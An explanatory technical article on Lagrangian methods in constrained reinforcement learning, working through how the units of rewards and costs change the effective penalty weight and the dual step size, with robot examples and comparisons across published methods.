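# Reward and Cost Scaling in Constrained Reinforcement Learning

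## How a learned penalty enters constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It picks actions using its policy, π, which assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and learning adjusts its weights. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode, and J_R(π) is the average return of policy π. Many algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that nearer rewards count for more.

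Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, for something the designer wants to limit, such as collisions or wear on a machine. J_C(π) is the expected total cost of an episode, and the cost limit d is the largest expected total that the designer allows. A decision problem with a reward to maximize and one or more limited costs is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a framework that the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.)

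Much of the field's practice goes back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei described the suite and tested the first algorithms on it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot earns reward for reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box, and by default it incurs a cost of 1 at any step on which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the experiments set a cost limit of 25 per episode, so the robot could behave unsafely on up to 2.5% of its steps. In *CRAX*, a 2026 benchmark, a policy still counts as safe when its episode cost stays below 25.

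The running example here is a robot of this kind. Its episodes cost 50 on average, against a limit of 25.

### The Lagrangian and the dual update

The robot's problem is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A designer can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unit of cost and then run an ordinary algorithm, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing useful. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) remark in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

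Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training instead. They replace the constrained problem with a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. It is measured in reward per unit of cost, so its size means little without the units of both. The agent chooses π to maximize L, while the training algorithm chooses λ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without bound. If the policy's cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximizing L over policies is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step, where r and c are that step's reward and cost.

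To find λ, the algorithm takes small steps down the slope of L in λ. That slope is −(J_C − d), which gives the dual update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is the dual step size. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack, and it never goes below zero. In the running example λ starts at 0 and η is 0.01, so the first update gives

λ = max(0, 0 + 0.01 × (50 − 25)) = 0.25.

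If the next batch of episodes has an average cost of 40, λ goes up by another 0.15, to 0.40. A batch averaging 20 would bring it down by 0.05. Until λ hits its floor of zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all violations so far, with slack counted as negative violation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this as integral control, a standard method in engineering. As is well known, the method tends to overshoot, because λ keeps growing for as long as the cost is above the limit and so is highest just as the cost comes down to the limit. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

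The multiplier's optimal value, usually written λ\*, is the slope at d of the curve that plots the best attainable return against the cost limit. This slope is the extra return the agent could gain per additional unit of allowed cost. If raising the robot's limit from 25 to 26 would add 0.4 to the best attainable return, λ\* is about 0.4. When λ is well below that, the agent gains by exceeding the limit, and when λ is well above it, the agent gives up return to avoid cost that the limit allows. If the limit does not bind, λ\* is zero. Paternain and colleagues proved that, when rewards are bounded and some policy keeps its costs strictly below the limits, the best attainable value of L, minimized over λ, equals the best constrained return, even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

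In practice, the slope and λ\* vary a lot. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced the curve for eight tasks by training policies at 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. In a task where a simple robot runs in a circle, return rose steeply until the allowed cost reached about 20, then flattened. For a one-legged hopping robot, the curve was steep, then flatter, then steep again above a cost of about 300. The proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on the ideal curve never getting steeper as the cost limit rises, so the second steep section presumably comes from imperfect training or noise rather than the task.

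Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, because the slope of the best attainable L depends on the cost of the best policy for the current λ, and the cost of a half-trained policy only approximates that cost. In the main algorithm that Paternain and colleagues analyze, the agent learns a nearly optimal policy for the current λ before each dual update. They ran tests on a small grid where the agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap between the two problems effectively vanished with exact policy optimization, and closed more slowly with a single policy step per dual update. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) explains that the value estimates guiding the policy must change faster than the policy itself, and gives the resulting three speeds as a reason such methods are hard to tune.

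How much slower λ must be depends on the proof. In one theorem of *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), aiming for a tenfold smaller error makes the policy step ten times larger and the dual step ten thousand times smaller. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), however, lists several methods whose guarantees hold with equal step sizes for both. The usual requirement still appears in new algorithms such as *PPO-EAL* (2026), a robot control method that separates the two speeds to meet it. Stooke and colleagues note that with a slow multiplier, the agent may go through many unsafe versions of its policy before the penalty takes full effect.

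### Critics and advantages

To improve a policy, an algorithm must identify which actions were better than usual. The return alone is a poor measure of this, because a robot that starts next to its goal will get a high return whatever it does. Most algorithms therefore train a critic, a second network that predicts how much future reward the current policy will collect from a given state. The reward advantage A_R of an action is how much the expected return after taking it exceeds the policy's average return from that state.

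Suppose the critic predicts 10.0 for the robot's present state. The robot moves, receives a reward of 0.5 and arrives in a state for which the critic predicts 11.0. With γ = 0.99, the simplest estimate of the advantage is

A_R = 0.5 + 0.99 × 11.0 − 10.0 = 1.39.

Practical systems usually combine such estimates over many later steps, using generalized advantage estimation, but the principle is the same.

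Cost gets the same treatment. A cost critic predicts future cost, and the cost advantage A_C is the extra cost that an action brings compared with the policy's average. Say the same move took the robot through a hazard, for a cost of 1, and the cost critic's prediction went from 3.0 to 4.0. Then A_C = 1 + 0.99 × 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.96. The Lagrangian weighs the two by the multiplier, which gives the combined advantage

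A = A_R − λA_C.

At λ = 0.25 the move is worth 1.39 − 0.49 = 0.90, so the policy should make it more often. Its value falls to zero at λ ≈ 0.71 and reaches −0.57 at λ = 1, where the policy should make it less often.

A single critic trained on r − λc would also work in principle, and some earlier methods used one. Stooke and colleagues keep two critics because λ may change rapidly. Each change would make a single critic's predictions out of date, but separate predictions of reward and cost stay valid and only need to be reweighted.

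The most common way to turn advantages into a policy update is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each recorded action, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. The basic objective is the average of this ratio times the advantage, so raising the probability of actions with positive advantages increases it. The data provide little information about policies far from the one that collected them, so PPO clips the ratio to a narrow band, often 0.8 to 1.2, and takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. With that band, if an action's old probability was 0.10, the objective stops improving once the new probability rises above 0.12 for a positive advantage or falls below 0.08 for a negative one.

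Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without a critic. Its main use is in training language models, where a critic is expensive. For each prompt the model produces a group of G outputs, each output i receives a reward R_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If four answers to a mathematics question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token of an answer shares that answer's advantage. As *MDP-GRPO* (2026) describes it, the rest of GRPO is PPO's clipped objective plus a penalty on policy drift, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines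 GRPO with a Lagrangian. Its costs are indicators of whether an output or a run broke a rule, so the limit is a rate of violations, such as 1%.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with the combined advantage and a multiplier that the dual update adjusts. Ray and colleagues tested it on all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks. On average, its constraint violation was 2.6% of unconstrained PPO's, and its return was 24% of PPO's. It remains a standard baseline, and *CRAX* includes it along with several descendants. One iteration for the running example goes as follows, in the order that Stooke and colleagues give for their general algorithm.

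1. Collect data. The robot runs its current policy for 30 episodes, or 30,000 steps, and records every state, action, reward and cost. The average cost per episode is 50.
2. Update λ. The dual update compares 50 with the limit of 25 and moves λ from 0 to 0.25.
3. Fit the critics. The reward critic and the cost critic each train on the new data, so that their predictions match what followed each state.
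4. Compute advantages. Every one of the 30,000 steps gets a reward advantage and a cost advantage, which combine into A_R − 0.25A_C.
5. Update the policy. PPO makes several passes over the batch with the clipped objective, holding λ at 0.25 throughout. Then the robot collects new data.

The source code of OmniSafe, a widely used open-source library, also updates the multiplier before the policy, but the library's tutorial, *Lagrangian Methods*, places this update after all the policy updates. In the tutorial's order, the robot's first policy update would still use λ = 0 and ignore cost. OmniSafe combines the reward and cost advantages before clipping, whereas FSRL, another library, clips only the reward term.

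OmniSafe and Stooke et al. also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ. Without the division, a large λ would produce very large policy updates and could destabilize learning. At λ = 0.25, the division gives reward a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2, the same 4:1 ratio as before.

The first step of λ also depends on the optimizer. Many libraries pass the violation to Adam, which adapts its step to the size of recent gradients, instead of applying the plain dual update. The sample code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* has the same episode cost (50) and limit (25) as the robot, with a learning rate of 0.035 and an initial λ of 0.001. The plain rule would raise λ to 0.876. Adam's first step is the learning rate times the sign of the violation, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) explains, so λ only reaches about 0.036. The running example uses the plain rule.

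The loop uses cost in two places. Step 2 averages the cost totals from 30 episodes and uses that average to update λ. Step 4 uses cost advantages, one for each of the 30,000 steps, to determine which actions the policy should avoid. The limit d appears only in the dual update, so whether the robot is over or under its limit affects the policy update only through λ.

The two quantities add up cost differently. Episode totals in Safety Gym are undiscounted, so a collision counts as 1 whenever it happens. The cost critic usually discounts. Spoor and colleagues, for example, use γ = 0.99 for cost, so a collision 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37. OmniSafe has separate settings for the cost discount and for standardizing the cost advantages, and changing either alters step 4 but not the formula in step 2.

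## Why the same multiplier can be a weak or a strong penalty

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. At λ = 1, the agent should accept an extra unit of cost only if it brings more than one unit of reward. If the robot's designer multiplies all rewards by 10 and leaves λ at 1, the penalty for a hazard becomes a tenth as large relative to the reward for a goal.

### An exchange rate and its units

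*CLAUSE* (2025) answers questions by searching a network of linked facts. It maximizes accuracy under limits on the links it explores, the interaction steps it takes and the tokens it uses, with a separate multiplier for each limit. The best multiplier for steps is the accuracy that one more step would add on average, and the best multiplier for tokens is the accuracy that one more token would add. Counting tokens in thousands would make the best token multiplier 1,000 times larger without changing the best policy.

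The general rule takes only a few lines. Suppose a designer multiplies every reward by a positive constant ρ, and every cost, together with the limit, by a positive constant a. The new problem is to maximize ρJ_R subject to aJ_C ≤ ad. Dividing the constraint by a gives back J_C ≤ d, so the same policies are allowed, and multiplying all returns by ρ does not change which policy has the highest. The best policy is therefore the same. The new Lagrangian is

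ρJ_R − λ(aJ_C − ad) = ρ[J_R − (aλ/ρ)(J_C − d)].

The square bracket holds the original Lagrangian with aλ/ρ in place of λ. This quantity is the effective penalty weight,

w = aλ/ρ,

and two runs in different units put the same price on cost when their values of w are equal. At the optimum w equals the original λ\*, so the multiplier that the rescaled problem needs is

new λ\* = (ρ/a) × old λ\*.

The curve of best return against cost limit gives the same result. Rescaling stretches its vertical axis by ρ and its horizontal axis by a, which multiplies every slope by ρ/a.

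The robot's λ\* was about 0.4. The table lists λ\* in other units and how strong a penalty λ = 1 would be in each.

| Version of the robot's task | ρ | a | Cost limit | λ\* | w at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Rewards ten times larger | 10 | 1 | 25 | 4 | 0.1 |
| An unsafe step costs 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Cost as a share of the 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 400 | 0.001 |
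| Rewards and costs both ten times larger | 10 | 10 | 250 | 0.4 | 1 |

A multiplier of λ = 1 is two and a half times too large when cost is in its original units, and 400 times too small when cost is measured as a share of steps. The rule holds only if the designer rescales the limit along with the costs. Dividing the costs by 10 but leaving the limit at 25 has the same effect as raising the limit to 250 in the original units, so a robot with an average cost of 50 would be well within it.

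Stooke and colleagues stated the reward half of this rule and tested it on a Safety Gym navigation task, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three learned multipliers were almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as the rule predicts. With the largest rewards, λ had not yet reached its full value because it had to rise further with the same dual step size.

The useful range of multipliers can be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tests fixed penalties on Ant-Circle, a task for a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the policies maximized reward but incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 they minimized cost and never learned to earn any reward. A tenfold change in the cost units would be enough to move a run from one failure to the other, even with λ unchanged.

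### Gradients, spreads and averages

The effective penalty weight makes runs in different units comparable, but it does not measure how far the penalty shifts the policy. Two ratios measure this shift, which depends on how much the available actions differ in reward and in cost.

Two ratios measure the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. The first, λ‖∇J_C‖/‖∇J_R‖, compares gradients. The gradient ∇J_R lists the rate at which the return changes with each weight in the policy network, and its length ‖∇J_R‖ is the strength of the pull toward reward. The penalty's pull has length λ‖∇J_C‖. The second ratio, λσ_C/σ_R, compares the spread of the advantages in a batch, where σ_C and σ_R are the standard deviations of A_C and A_R. Neither ratio has units. Rescaling multiplies the cost terms by a and the reward terms by ρ, so both ratios stay the same if λ is multiplied by ρ/a, as the rule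 requires.

Suppose the robot comes to a fork. The short route earns a reward of 1, the long route earns 0, and the policy takes each route half the time, so the reward advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The table compares three arrangements of the hazards at λ = 1.

| Hazards | Cost of short route | Cost of long route | Average cost | Gradient ratio | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
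| Large gap | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1 with probability 60%, else 0 | 1 with probability 40%, else 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The average cost is 0.5 in every row, and the dual update depends only on the average, so it would change λ by the same amount in each. But the penalties are very different. With the small gap, the short route has a cost advantage of 0.1 and a combined advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the robot should take it more often. With the large gap, the combined advantage is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer either route. For the robot to be indifferent with the small gap, λ would have to be 5.

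A constant that applies to every action has no direct effect on the policy. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for steering robots through crowds, makes this point about the term λd in the Lagrangian, which does not depend on the action and so has an advantage of zero. Likewise, if the designer adds 0.02 to the cost of each of the 1,000 steps in an episode, J_C rises by 20 and the dual update changes, but every action's cost advantage stays the same.

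The random hazards separate the two ratios. The short route is only slightly worse on average, so the gradient ratio is 0.2, as with the small gap. But a single visit costs either 0 or 1, so the sampled cost advantages are as spread out as with the large gap. Most of that spread is luck, and the penalty multiplies it. The variance of the combined advantage is

Var(A_R − λA_C) = Var(A_R) + λ²Var(A_C) − 2λCov(A_R, A_C).

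The middle term grows with the square of λ and soon dominates. At λ = 2, the short route is still the better choice, with an average combined advantage of 0.3. Yet 60% of visits to it end in a cost of 1 and a combined advantage of 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, and the other 40% give +1.5. Most samples therefore have the wrong sign. To estimate the average to within a standard error of 0.1, the robot needs about 100 visits at λ = 2 and about 400 at λ = 4, where the average has also shrunk to 0.1. A larger multiplier thus makes the policy more cautious and its updates noisier at the same time. (Some algorithms standardize the two sets of advantages before combining them, which makes the spread ratio equal to λ but leaves the noise in.)

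Both ratios drift during training even if λ and the units stay fixed. Early on, the robot rarely reaches a goal whatever it does, so its actions differ little in reward. Once it can navigate, a good turn and a bad one lead to very different returns, and σ_R grows. Meanwhile, it learns to avoid hazards, so its cost varies less. The standard deviation of the cost per step is 0.22 when 5% of steps are unsafe and 0.10 when 1% are. Suppose σ_R rises from 0.2 to 1 while σ_C falls from 0.6 to 0.3. At λ = 1, the spread ratio drops from 3 to 0.3, so a penalty that at first outweighed the reward becomes a minor correction. The drift can also reverse, because the reward gradient shrinks again once the policy earns most of the reward it can. Stooke and colleagues note that the balance between reward and cost can change considerably within one run, and that the multiplier then has to adjust.

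At the best constrained policy, no small change can raise the return without raising the cost, so the reward and penalty gradients cancel, giving ∇J_R = λ\*∇J_C. If the limit binds, the gradient ratio there is exactly 1, whatever the task and the units. The spread ratio has no such fixed value. In the random hazards example, the gradients cancel at λ = 5, where the spread ratio is 5.

### Weights that sum to one

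With u = λ/(1 + λ), the usual division by 1 + λ turns the combined advantage into

(A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)A_R − uA_C.

The two weights sum to one, so the result lies between A_R and −A_C no matter how large λ grows. Stooke and colleagues suggest that a training algorithm could adjust u directly, since it runs only from 0 to 1, but they left this for future work. However, the ratio of the weights is still λ, which has units.

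Dividing by 1 + λ also makes the length of the policy update depend on the units of reward and cost. Suppose w = 1. In the original units λ is also 1, and the update uses (A_R − A_C)/2. If the designer divides the costs and the limit by 10, λ has to rise to 10 to keep w at 1. The numerator does not change, because 10 × A_C/10 = A_C, but the denominator rises to 11, so a plain gradient step keeps its direction but is 5.5 times shorter. In general, the factor in front of A_R − wA_C is ρ/(1 + λ). Multiplying the rewards by 10 instead also raises λ to 10, but the factor is then 10/11, and the step is nearly twice as long as the original.

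Most implementations train the policy with Adam, which cancels nearly all of this. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every gradient is 5.5 times smaller, the numerator and denominator both shrink by that factor, so the step is the same except for the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator.

The cancellation is complete only when the factor is steady. If λ jumps from 0 to 10, the gradients shrink quickly, but Adam's usual settings average the squared gradients over about the last 1,000 updates, so the steps are too short for a while. Many versions of PPO also add a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which has a fixed weight and is not divided by the factor. Dividing the advantages by 11 instead of 2 makes that bonus 5.5 times stronger relative to the advantages, and Adam cannot correct for this.

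Bounded weights predate Stooke and colleagues' paper. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) minimized a cost while keeping the reward above a floor, so their λ multiplied the reward and had units of cost per unit of reward. An untrained policy misses the floor, so λ can grow very large early in training. They found that large swings in the combined value estimates made learning unstable, so they divided by 1 + λ and adjusted the logarithm of λ, with a cap.

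One test used a real robot arm that had to reach a target while keeping a cube in view of a camera. All the weight was on visibility at first, but it later shifted to about 80% on reaching and 20% on visibility. This split is fairly easy to interpret because both signals had a maximum of 1 per step. If the reaching signal had gone up to 10 instead, the same trade-off would have appeared as 29% on reaching and 71% on visibility.

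Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to several constraints at once, for characters in video games. Each constraint k has an adjustable number z_k, the reward has a number z_0, and a softmax turns them into weights that sum to one:

weight of k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

One experiment tested the bound by giving an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and replacing it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the weight on the impossible constraint kept growing, the critic's error diverged and performance collapsed, whereas training stayed stable with the softmax.

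The ratio of a constraint's weight to the reward's weight is exp(z_k − z_0), which is the ordinary multiplier. If a cost is divided by 10, z_k must rise by ln 10, or about 2.3, to keep the penalty the same relative to the reward. The softmax also divides a fixed total weight among the reward and the constraints, so with five constraints and equal z, the reward gets a sixth of the weight. In Roy and colleagues' test with five constraints, the agent learned to satisfy them all but failed at its main task until they added task success as a further constraint.

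*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* limits λ in a different way, which depends even more strongly on units. It subtracts (ω/2)λ² from the multiplier's objective, where ω is a small constant. For any given policy, the best λ is then the violation divided by ω. Dividing the costs by 10 makes this λ ten times smaller, but λ would have to be ten times larger to keep the penalty equally strong, so w falls by a factor of 100. With this method, rescaling changes the final policy as well as the path training takes to it. The paper's analysis assumes costs between 0 and 1 per step and rewards between −1 and 0, which fixes the units.

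### Useful multipliers in different tasks

Useful multipliers differ because tasks vary in difficulty as well as in units. How much reward an agent gives up to avoid cost depends on how close the hazards are to the goals and how hard it is to learn a way around them.

Bohez and colleagues' experiments with a simulated four-legged robot separate the two influences. The reward was the robot's speed in meters per second, and the cost was mainly its motors' power in watts. The researchers compared their method with fixed penalties between 0.0001 and 0.003 meters per second per watt. These numbers are small only because power is measured in watts; per kilowatt, they would range from 0.1 to 3.

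A single policy had to walk at different target speeds. With a penalty of 0.001, it came within 0.02 m/s of every target up to 0.3 m/s, but it was 0.1 m/s too slow when the target was 0.5 m/s. With a penalty of 0.0003, it nearly matched the 0.5 m/s target but was 0.21 m/s too fast when the target was 0.1 m/s. The units were the same in every case, so converting units could not have produced one penalty that suited all speeds.

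Roy and colleagues searched by hand for fixed penalties on costs that were all indicators, equal to 1 at any step where the agent did the unwanted thing. With two constraints, looking at a marker and staying out of lava, they tried 49 pairs of penalties, and only two pairs gave policies that met both constraints and did well at the main task. The larger penalty was 20 times the smaller in one of those pairs and 4 times the smaller in the other. With three constraints, none of the 343 combinations they tried worked.

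Spoor and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison. They estimated λ\* for eight tasks, at two cost limits each, from curves of return and cost at different fixed multipliers. The third column of the table gives the average cost when they trained with the λ\* estimated for a cost limit of 25.

| Task | λ\* at limit 25 | Cost reached with it | λ\* at the other limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 4.8 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
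| Goal | 2.31 | 25.5 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 14.1 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 28.1 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 6.3 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 3.0 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 4.8 | 0.79 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.5 | 0.61 (limit 400) |

At the same limit of 25, the estimated multiplier ranges from 0.73 for pushing a box to 4.33 for pressing buttons, a roughly sixfold difference. In every task, the stricter limit needs the larger multiplier.

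Units explain little of this spread, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient in all their runs to match the length of the reward gradient. Their λ is therefore the ratio of the two gradients in the update, and a value of 4.33 means that the penalty gradient is 4.33 times as long as the reward gradient. In the original units, the fixed-multiplier policy for Goal gained 18 units of return for 17 units of extra cost between its two limits, or about 1.1 per unit. For Walker2d, a two-legged running robot, the gain was 1,665 for 407, or about 4.1 per unit. Each unit of extra cost thus brought more return in Walker2d, yet its balanced multiplier is about half of Goal's. Spoor and colleagues attribute the generally steeper curves of the running tasks to the scale of their returns and costs.

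The estimates are rough. In five of the eight tasks, training with the estimated λ\* for a limit of 25 gave an average cost below 7, so the penalty was much too strong. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of the deviations to the smoothing of their curves. A gradient ratio should also settle at 1 in every task if the gradients are exact and training is complete, so the spread in the table presumably includes noise and unfinished learning as well as real differences between the tasks. They also warn that a steep curve means the limit is restrictive, not that the task is hard to learn.

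Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, reported an even wider range for a multiplier that acts after training. Their policy is a transformer that adapts to a new task from the history of its own actions, rewards and costs, while its weights stay fixed. The method scales each action's probability by exp(−λĉ), where λ is the multiplier and ĉ is the predicted cost of the next step divided by the standard deviation of the cost in that environment's training data.

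The upper bound for λ in each environment came from testing eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 on training tasks. It was the largest value up to which the average final return stayed above 75% of the return without a penalty. The bound was 1 in a grid world with hidden obstacles, 10 for a car driving to a goal and for the running robot HalfCheetah, and 30 for a simpler point robot driving to a goal and for the four-legged Ant. The tested values were about a factor of three apart, so the gap between 10 and 30 is a single step.

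The units of cost cannot explain a thirtyfold range, because dividing by the standard deviation had already removed them. Kwon and colleagues prove a result that partly explains it. For a given history, as λ rises, the expected predicted cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of ĉ across the policy's possible actions. If that variance is 0.5 in one task and 0.005 in another, a small increase in λ lowers the expected predicted cost 100 times as much in the first. The standard deviation is calculated over the whole data set, and the actions available to an agent at one moment may differ far less in cost. In a grid world, one available move may hit an obstacle while another avoids it. For a running robot, a slight change in the force at one joint probably makes little difference to the cost of the very next step, so λ has to be much larger to have any effect.

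A larger λ did not always reduce violations. In both driving tasks, the share of episodes over budget went up and down as the fixed multiplier grew, perhaps because ĉ covers only the next step and misses the costs that a cautious move can lead to later.

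## How rescaling costs changes the dual step size

If a designer multiplies all costs and the cost limit by 10, the optimal multiplier λ becomes ten times smaller. But the measured violation becomes ten times larger, so the dual update raises λ ten times faster. Because λ also multiplies costs that are ten times larger, the penalty in the original units grows 100 times faster, even though the dual step size η has not changed.

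### Two factors of a

Suppose the designer multiplies rewards by ρ, and costs and the limit by a. Leaving out the floor at zero, the dual update becomes

new λ = λ + η(aJ_C − ad) = λ + ηa(J_C − d).

The effective penalty weight is w = aλ/ρ, so multiplying both sides by a/ρ gives

new w = w + (a²/ρ)η(J_C − d).

The floor doesn't change this result, because w is zero exactly when λ is. The effective dual step size is therefore (a²/ρ)η, where one factor of a comes from the measured violation and the other from the penalty. The units of η give the same result. The multiplier λ has units of reward per unit of cost, and η is the change in λ per unit of cost, so η has units of reward per unit of cost squared.

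The table applies the rule to the robot's first update, with η = 0.01, an average cost of 50 and a limit of 25 in the original units. The last column gives the combined advantage A_R − wA_C for the move through a hazard, which had a reward advantage of 1.39 and a cost advantage of 1.96.

| Version of the robot's task | Violation | λ after one update | w after one update | Combined advantage, original units |
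|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Costs and limit times 10 | 250 | 2.5 | 25 | −47.6 |
| Rewards times 10 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.34 |
| All three times 10 | 250 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −3.51 |

In the original units, the right w for the robot is about 0.4, and two batches with the same violation would take w slightly past that. With larger costs, one batch takes w to more than 60 times the right value. With larger rewards, w would need 16 batches to reach the right value. In the last row, λ\* is still 0.4, but w moves ten times as fast.

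To keep w on its original path, the designer has to multiply η by ρ/a² and the starting value λ₀ by ρ/a. With costs ten times larger, η becomes 0.0001. The first update then gives λ = 0.0001 × 250 = 0.025, and w is 0.25 again.

A convergence bound provides a check. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the gap between the optimum and the best multiplier found in K updates. Apart from the error due to imperfect policies, their bound for a single constraint is

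(λ₀ − λ\*)²/(2ηK) + ηG²/2,

where G is an upper limit on the size of the violation. A larger η shrinks the first term and increases the second, and the sum is smallest at η = |λ₀ − λ\*|/(G√K). Rescaling multiplies the numerator by ρ/a and G by a, so the best η changes by ρ/a². If the designer makes costs ten times larger and leaves η alone, the first term becomes 100 times smaller and the second 100 times larger.

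Rescaling the costs but not the limit changes the constraint, and no choice of η can correct for that. If costs are ten times larger and the limit is still 25, λ would rise by 2.25 after every batch under a policy that just met the original constraint.

When there are several constraints, each has its own a. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that computes costs from rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Each rule has its own multiplier, but all the multipliers share one dual step size. Multiplying one rule's cost and limit by 10 would make its penalty adapt 100 times faster, while the other penalties would adapt at the same speed as before.

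### Other rules for updating λ

The a²/ρ factor applies to plain gradient steps on λ. With Adam, λ moves by ηs, where s is a ratio of running averages that does not change when the designer multiplies every violation by a. Each update therefore moves w by (a/ρ)ηs, so the factor is a/ρ instead of a²/ρ. The ratio s is 1 on the first update if the cost is above the limit, stays near 1 while the violation is steady, and falls toward zero when violations and slack alternate.

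With SafePO's settings (a learning rate of 0.035 and a starting value of 0.001), the first update raises λ to 0.036 in all four versions of the robot's task. The corresponding values of w are 0.036, 0.36, 0.0036 and 0.036. So under Adam, multiplying rewards and costs by the same number has no effect.

However, Adam's steps do not grow with the violation, so λ can take very long to reach a distant target. If cost is measured as a share of the episode's 1,000 steps, λ\* is 400, which λ would take about 11,400 updates to reach at 0.035 per update. The example configuration in OmniSafe's tutorial trains for 10 million steps in batches of 20,000, which allows only 500 updates. After those updates, λ would be at most about 17.5 and w 0.0175, less than a twentieth of the required value.

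Some methods update log λ, which keeps λ positive without a floor. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this in training language models, with one learned model that scores helpfulness as a reward and another that scores harm as a cost. By the chain rule, the slope of λ(J_C − d) in log λ is λ(J_C − d), so the update is

log λ ← log λ + ηλ(J_C − d).

In rescaled units, the step in log λ is ηλa(J_C − d). Since aλ = ρw, this equals ηρw(J_C − d), which no longer contains a. Log w differs from log λ only by a constant, so it changes by the same amount. The units of cost now affect w only through its starting value.

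Suppose the robot starts at λ₀ = 0.1. The first update adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 25 = 0.025 to log λ, which raises w from 0.1 to 0.1025. With costs ten times larger and λ₀ reduced to 0.01, the step is still 0.01 × 0.01 × 250 = 0.025, and w follows the same path. If λ₀ stays at 0.1, w starts at 1 and rises to 1.28 on the first update. If w starts too low, it can also stay too low for a long time, because the step is proportional to w.

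*Safe RLHF* started λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in its three training rounds, with dual step sizes of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. Its cost signal includes half of a penalty for drifting from the original model. Rescaling the cost model's scores does not change that penalty, so the cancellation is not exact in practice. A simpler rule adds η(J_C − d) to log λ, without the factor λ. Under that rule, log w changes by aη(J_C − d), which depends on the units of cost but not on those of reward.

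Applying Adam to log λ removes both factors. The gradient is ρw(J_C − d), but Adam cancels the constant ρ, so each update moves log w by ηs. At a learning rate of 0.035, each update with a steady violation multiplies λ by about 1.036. Starting from 0.001, λ takes about 171 updates to reach 0.4 and about 369 to reach 400. Applying Adam to λ itself takes 11,400 updates to reach 400.

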